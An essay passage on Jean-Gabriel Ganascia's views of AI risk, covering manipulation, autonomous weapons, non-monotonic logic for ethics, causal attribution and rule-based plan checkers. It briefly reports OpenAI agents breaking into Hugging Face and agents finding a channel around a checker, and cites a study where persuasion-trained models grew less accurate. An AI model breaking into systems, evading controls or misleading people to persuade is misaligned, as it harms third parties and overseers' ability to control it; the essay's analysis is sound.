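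Jordan, an American who now works at the French computing institute Inria in Paris, holds the view closest to Ganascia's. He dismisses superintelligence as science fiction. He attributes to Geoffrey Hinton the argument that we have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon, so that many copies could pool what they learn and improve exponentially. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. That goes too far, because copies of a neural network already pool what they learn during training by sharing the adjustments to their weights. But it is fair to doubt whether this leads to exponential improvement. The interview also appeared two days before OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

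Jordan is more persuasive about last summer's break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He acknowledged that "fear marketing" played some part in how people told the story, but he mainly blamed bad engineering. He said chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. He treats the danger as real, and his criticism holds whether or not the people running the experiment believed in a Singularity.

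## The dangers he considers real and his work on machine ethics

Ganascia does think AI is dangerous. The dangers he names come from people who use machines to gain power over other people.

### Platforms, tracking and deception

In *Le mythe de la Singularité*, Ganascia argues that large internet companies are taking over work that used to belong to the state, such as establishing people's identity or issuing money. Two years after the book came out, Facebook announced its own currency, Libra, which showed that he was right about the ambition. But central banks and finance ministers objected, and the project closed in early 2022 without launching.

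His next book on the subject, *Servitudes virtuelles* (2022), is about individuals. According to Seuil's announcement, it argues that people no longer live in chains, but digital technology holds them captive in other ways. Companies and others use AI to manipulate, without people's knowledge, the texts, images and sounds that record and influence their lives. Ganascia compares deception in an information society to counterfeit money. The comparison is apt because forged notes harm the people who accept them and also make everyone else suspicious of real ones.

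The announcement also mentions close tracking and techniques that could control the brain's desires. Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that Musk's brain implants would lead to the worst dictatorship ever imagined. This fear is also about the future, since today's implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, but nobody can use one to insert a chosen belief.

In *L'I.A. expliquée aux humains*, Ganascia (2024) redefines words such as "agent", "robot" and "intelligence" for general readers and traces AI from Babylonian algorithms through Greek automata to Pascal's calculating machine. He evidently still thinks that much of the fear of AI comes from confusion about words.

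Researchers have measured manipulation fairly well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to language models about political issues and recorded their opinions before and after. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This supports Ganascia's worry about deception, although the participants were paid and so had a reason to keep talking. The study gives less support to his worry about tracking, because giving the model personal information about the participant made it only slightly more persuasive.

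Machines can also influence people without anyone intending it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) cites an experiment in which Indian writers used text suggestions from a Western language model. Their style moved towards Western norms and lost some of its local detail. Presumably nobody at the company behind the model wanted this, so Ganascia's advice to be wary of the owners would not have prevented it.

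He also told Visionary Marketing that machines must never make decisions on their own. In practice, a person with the final say may stop checking the machine's recommendations. A recruiter with a ranked list of 400 applications will probably read only the top twenty, so the program has in effect rejected the other 380, even if the recruiter officially makes the decision.

### Autonomous weapons

Ganascia rejects the best-known case for banning autonomous weapons. At an AI conference in Buenos Aires in 2015, researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention". By 2018 more than 3,700 researchers had signed it, along with about 20,000 other people, including Musk and Stephen Hawking. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) replied in detail in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*.

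They dislike the phrase "killer robot" because it suggests a machine that intends to kill, and nobody talks about a "killer missile". They also find "autonomous" unclear, since a laser-guided missile already steers itself to its target. An autonomous weapon would be new because people would describe its targets in advance and it would attack anything that matched, rather than a particular thing a soldier had aimed at.

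Ganascia and colleagues doubt that anyone can write good enough descriptions. Recognition software could match a tank or an airbase against stored examples, but it could not tell whether civilians were standing nearby. If people looking at photographs cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war, they cannot label the examples a machine would need to learn the difference. The laws of war also require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and respond proportionately, and there is no obvious way to turn either principle into objective criteria. Ganascia and colleagues expect such problems to delay the weapons the letter warned about, perhaps indefinitely.

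This would follow if armies waited until their weapons could obey the law, but an army that doesn't care about the law needs only a drone that hits roughly the right things. Ganascia and colleagues make a similar point when they say that people who fight dirty wars may not care much about precision.

They are also unconvinced by the letter's prediction that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap and everywhere. They argue that the weapons could not spread so quickly if only major powers could afford to develop them, and point out that few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. But the letter had already said that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials. The war in Ukraine has since shown that armies can produce huge numbers of armed drones cheaply. Some of these drones steer themselves over the last stretch once an operator has picked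 the target.

Ganascia and colleagues also wrote, incorrectly, that the US Defense Department had adopted a ten-year moratorium in 2012. The directive they cite required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it did not ban them.

Human Rights Watch (2016) rebutted 16 arguments against a ban on killer robots and called for a binding treaty. Acheson (2018) reported in *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots* that more than 380 partly autonomous weapon systems were in use or development in at least 12 countries. That figure makes it harder to call the danger remote, though "partly autonomous" is the kind of vague term Ganascia complains about.

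His better suggestion is to ask which functions people hand over to a program instead of arguing about autonomy in general. Few people have worried about automatic navigation, but automatic targeting raises the question of whom to prosecute when a weapon kills the wrong person.

### Lying to a murderer

Computational ethics means modelling moral reasoning in a form a computer can execute. In *Éthique et causalité*, Bourgne (2023) gives it two purposes: building ethical considerations into the decisions of AI systems, and using AI to represent and simulate moral reasoning. Gauvain Bourgne took over Ganascia's research team in September 2023, according to LIP6.

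*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) shows how this works with a 1790s dispute over whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where you have hidden your friend. Immanuel Kant held that you must not. The French writer Benjamin Constant replied that you owe the truth only to people who deserve it.

In classical logic, a new fact can add conclusions but can never remove one. This suits mathematics, but most everyday rules have exceptions that nobody could list in advance. In a non-monotonic logic, a new fact can make the program withdraw an earlier conclusion. Ganascia used answer set programming, in which "not" can mean "the program cannot prove this". Constant's position then needs three rules, slightly simplified here:

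- Tell the truth ← *not* (the listener is undeserving)
- Tell a lie ← the listener is undeserving
- The listener is undeserving ← the worst consequence of telling the truth is worse than a lie

Suppose first that a stranger asks where your friend is, and the program contains no facts about harm that could follow. It cannot prove that the stranger is undeserving, so the first rule applies and its answer is to tell the truth.

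If the program is then given the fact that telling the truth will lead to a murder, and the judgement that murder is worse than lying, the stranger counts as undeserving under the third rule. The first rule no longer applies, so the program withdraws its earlier answer and concludes from the second rule that you should lie. The rule about truthfulness remains in the program unchanged.

Ganascia wrote two other versions. One, based on Aristotle, selects the action whose worst consequence is least bad. If the programmer specifies only that lying and murder are both bad, half of the program's solutions involve telling the truth and half involve lying. To break the tie, someone has to add that lying is better than murder.

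In the Kantian version, everyone else may adopt any rule I adopt. If I claim a right to lie, everyone else can too, and then I can't trust anyone. The program rules out any world where there is nobody to trust, so truthfulness is the only rule it accepts. It does allow for individual liars. If Peter lies to prevent murders, I stop trusting Peter but can still trust other people.

Ganascia considers it an advantage of Constant's version that nobody has to state that lying is better than betraying a friend. That is true, but the third rule already builds in this choice, because it tests whether the murder is worse than the lie and never tests the reverse. The Kantian result also depends on how he wrote the program. Its rules for speaking don't include the listener, so they cannot express the maxim "lie only to murderers". Ganascia left the listener out deliberately, because he thinks Kant treated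 speech as a public act and Constant treated it as communication between two people. One benefit of writing a moral theory as a program is that a philosopher who disagrees can point to the line that needs changing.

### Causes and blame

To apply rules like these, a program has to work out what an action causes. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), Sarmiento, Inoue, Ganascia and colleagues found that most earlier programs took shortcuts. Some compared the world before and after an action and attributed every change to it. In the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If a hitman shoots one of these people before the trolley arrives, such a program wrongly blames the person at the switch for that death.

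The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. This fails when two causes would each have been enough on its own. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, use the example of an electric chair with a power source and two switches wired in parallel. Two people each close a switch. If only one of them had done so, the prisoner would still have died, so by the usual test neither of them caused the death. Sarmiento and colleagues note that firing squads have several soldiers partly so that nobody can say who fired the fatal shot.

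Under their definition, two actions overdetermine an outcome if it happens when both occur and when either occurs alone, but not when neither occurs. The group separates six kinds of case by whether one chain of events interrupts the other, whether the two work in the same way, and which finishes first. For example, if one assassin poisons a traveller's water and another empties the canteen before the traveller drinks, the second interrupts the first. Neither interrupts the other if both poison the same drink.

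The 2022 paper assigns causes in such cases using a test from the legal scholar Richard Wright. An act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The power source and the first switch are sufficient together, but the power source alone is not, so the first person is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second.

The answer can still depend on how someone describes the case. In another example from the 2025 paper, two bridges collapse across a river, one beyond the other, and a boat stops. The case falls into one category if the boat is described as stopping because there is an obstacle ahead, and into another if it is described as stopping because the river is blocked. Blame also depends on what people knew and intended, not only on causation. But Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse,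 and Misalignment*, call selecting the causes a critical first step in establishing liability. When an AI system does harm, its developer, the company that deployed it and the user may each blame the others.

### Rules for machines that learn

Ganascia's programs cannot look inside a large neural network and find its moral rules, because nobody wrote any there. They can check what a system proposes to do, provided someone has described the possible actions in a formal language. Hayshi, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, built a system of this kind with Ganascia for moving personal data between servers inside and outside the European Union:

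1. A planner proposes the cheapest way to do the task.
2. A legal checker tests every action in the plan against European data protection law and rejects the plan if any action fails.
3. The planner keeps proposing plans until it has enough legal ones.
4. An ethical checker ranks these and returns the best.

The ethical checker compares plans on six criteria in a fixed order: technical safety, sensitivity of the data, bias, efficiency, regulatory safety and using as little data as possible. A lower criterion counts only when plans tie on all the higher ones. If two plans are equal on the first three, a slightly more efficient plan beats one that uses far less personal data. Hayshi and colleagues say that they chose a simple ordering and that the checker picks the best available plan without judging whether any plan is morally right.

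A language model could take the planner's place. The checker would then guarantee that the actions it checks follow a given rule, such as never sending a certain file outside Europe. It would not help much with replies that flatter or mislead, because nobody has a formal description of all misleading sentences. It would also miss anything the model did through another channel, and the OpenAI agents that METR investigated found such a channel.

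AI companies mostly write principles in ordinary language instead and train models to follow them. This method covers far more situations, but it can't prove what the model will do in a new one. The two methods could be combined, with a trained model handling conversation and a rule-based program checking a short list of dangerous actions.

Sarmiento and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing solutions were still far from handling the complexity of real situations. Their example is an agent deciding whether to make a vaccine compulsory. The decision changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and again if most of them belong to one ethnic group. Someone has to tell the program that these facts matter. Ganascia's 2007 paper gives an everyday example of a software secretary that phoned its owner at three in the morning to report that a ten o'clock flight would be late.

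### Ethics committees and their critics

Ganascia has also chaired the ethics committees of the CNRS and the French employment service, and he belonged to CERNA, a French commission on the ethics of digital research. In October 2020, he called for serious thought about what limits to impose on AI, according to the CNRS Ethics Committee's notice of his interview with *Le Monde* (2020).

Yet in *Servitudes virtuelles*, according to Seuil, Ganascia criticizes such committees for mostly producing useless recommendations, and for sometimes repeating outdated fears while avoiding obvious risks such as tracking. He had chaired the CNRS committee until the year before, so he knew what he was criticizing. His own practical proposals are fairly modest. He wants people to keep control of machines, designers to add ethical checks, and scientists to debate a danger among themselves before they warn the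 public in the name of their field. They mostly concern researchers and engineers, although he thinks the main threat comes from the owners of the companies.

Pièces et main d'œuvre, an anti-technology group from Grenoble, sees Ganascia as part of the problem. Its pamphlet *Le Jean-Gabriel illustré* calls him a media technocrat who adjusts to the opinions of *Le Monde* as a thermometer does to a room. Much of the pamphlet is abuse. The anonymous writer mocks his belly and bow ties and guesses that his doctoral work was worthless.

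The group raises a serious objection to what it calls *critique d'accompagnement*, criticism that goes along with what it criticizes. It argues that an ethicist who sits on committees and proposes safeguards makes people more willing to accept a technology, and never asks whether anyone should build it. Ganascia is open to this charge because he works in AI and advises a public agency. But his complaint about useless recommendations is close to the group's own, and refusing to sit on a committee doesn't stop an agency from buying software. He does not appear to have answered the group publicly.

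### Present harms and loss of control

Ganascia's complaint about outdated fears assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this assumption in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other present harms. People were still more concerned about these present harms than about catastrophe.

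A committee that spends an afternoon on robot takeover has less time for other subjects, which makes its work different from reading headlines. This is the best case for Ganascia's view, though he does not seem to have replied to the objection directly. In the 2018 paper on weapons, he and his colleagues quote Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote that few people would sacrifice fifty years of advances in computing because of 1950s fears of a robot takeover.

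That is a reason not to stop research over a speculative danger, but it is a weak argument against less drastic precautions that address both kinds of risk. An outside tester who checks whether a model evades its controls can also check whether the company has trained it to persuade people with false claims.
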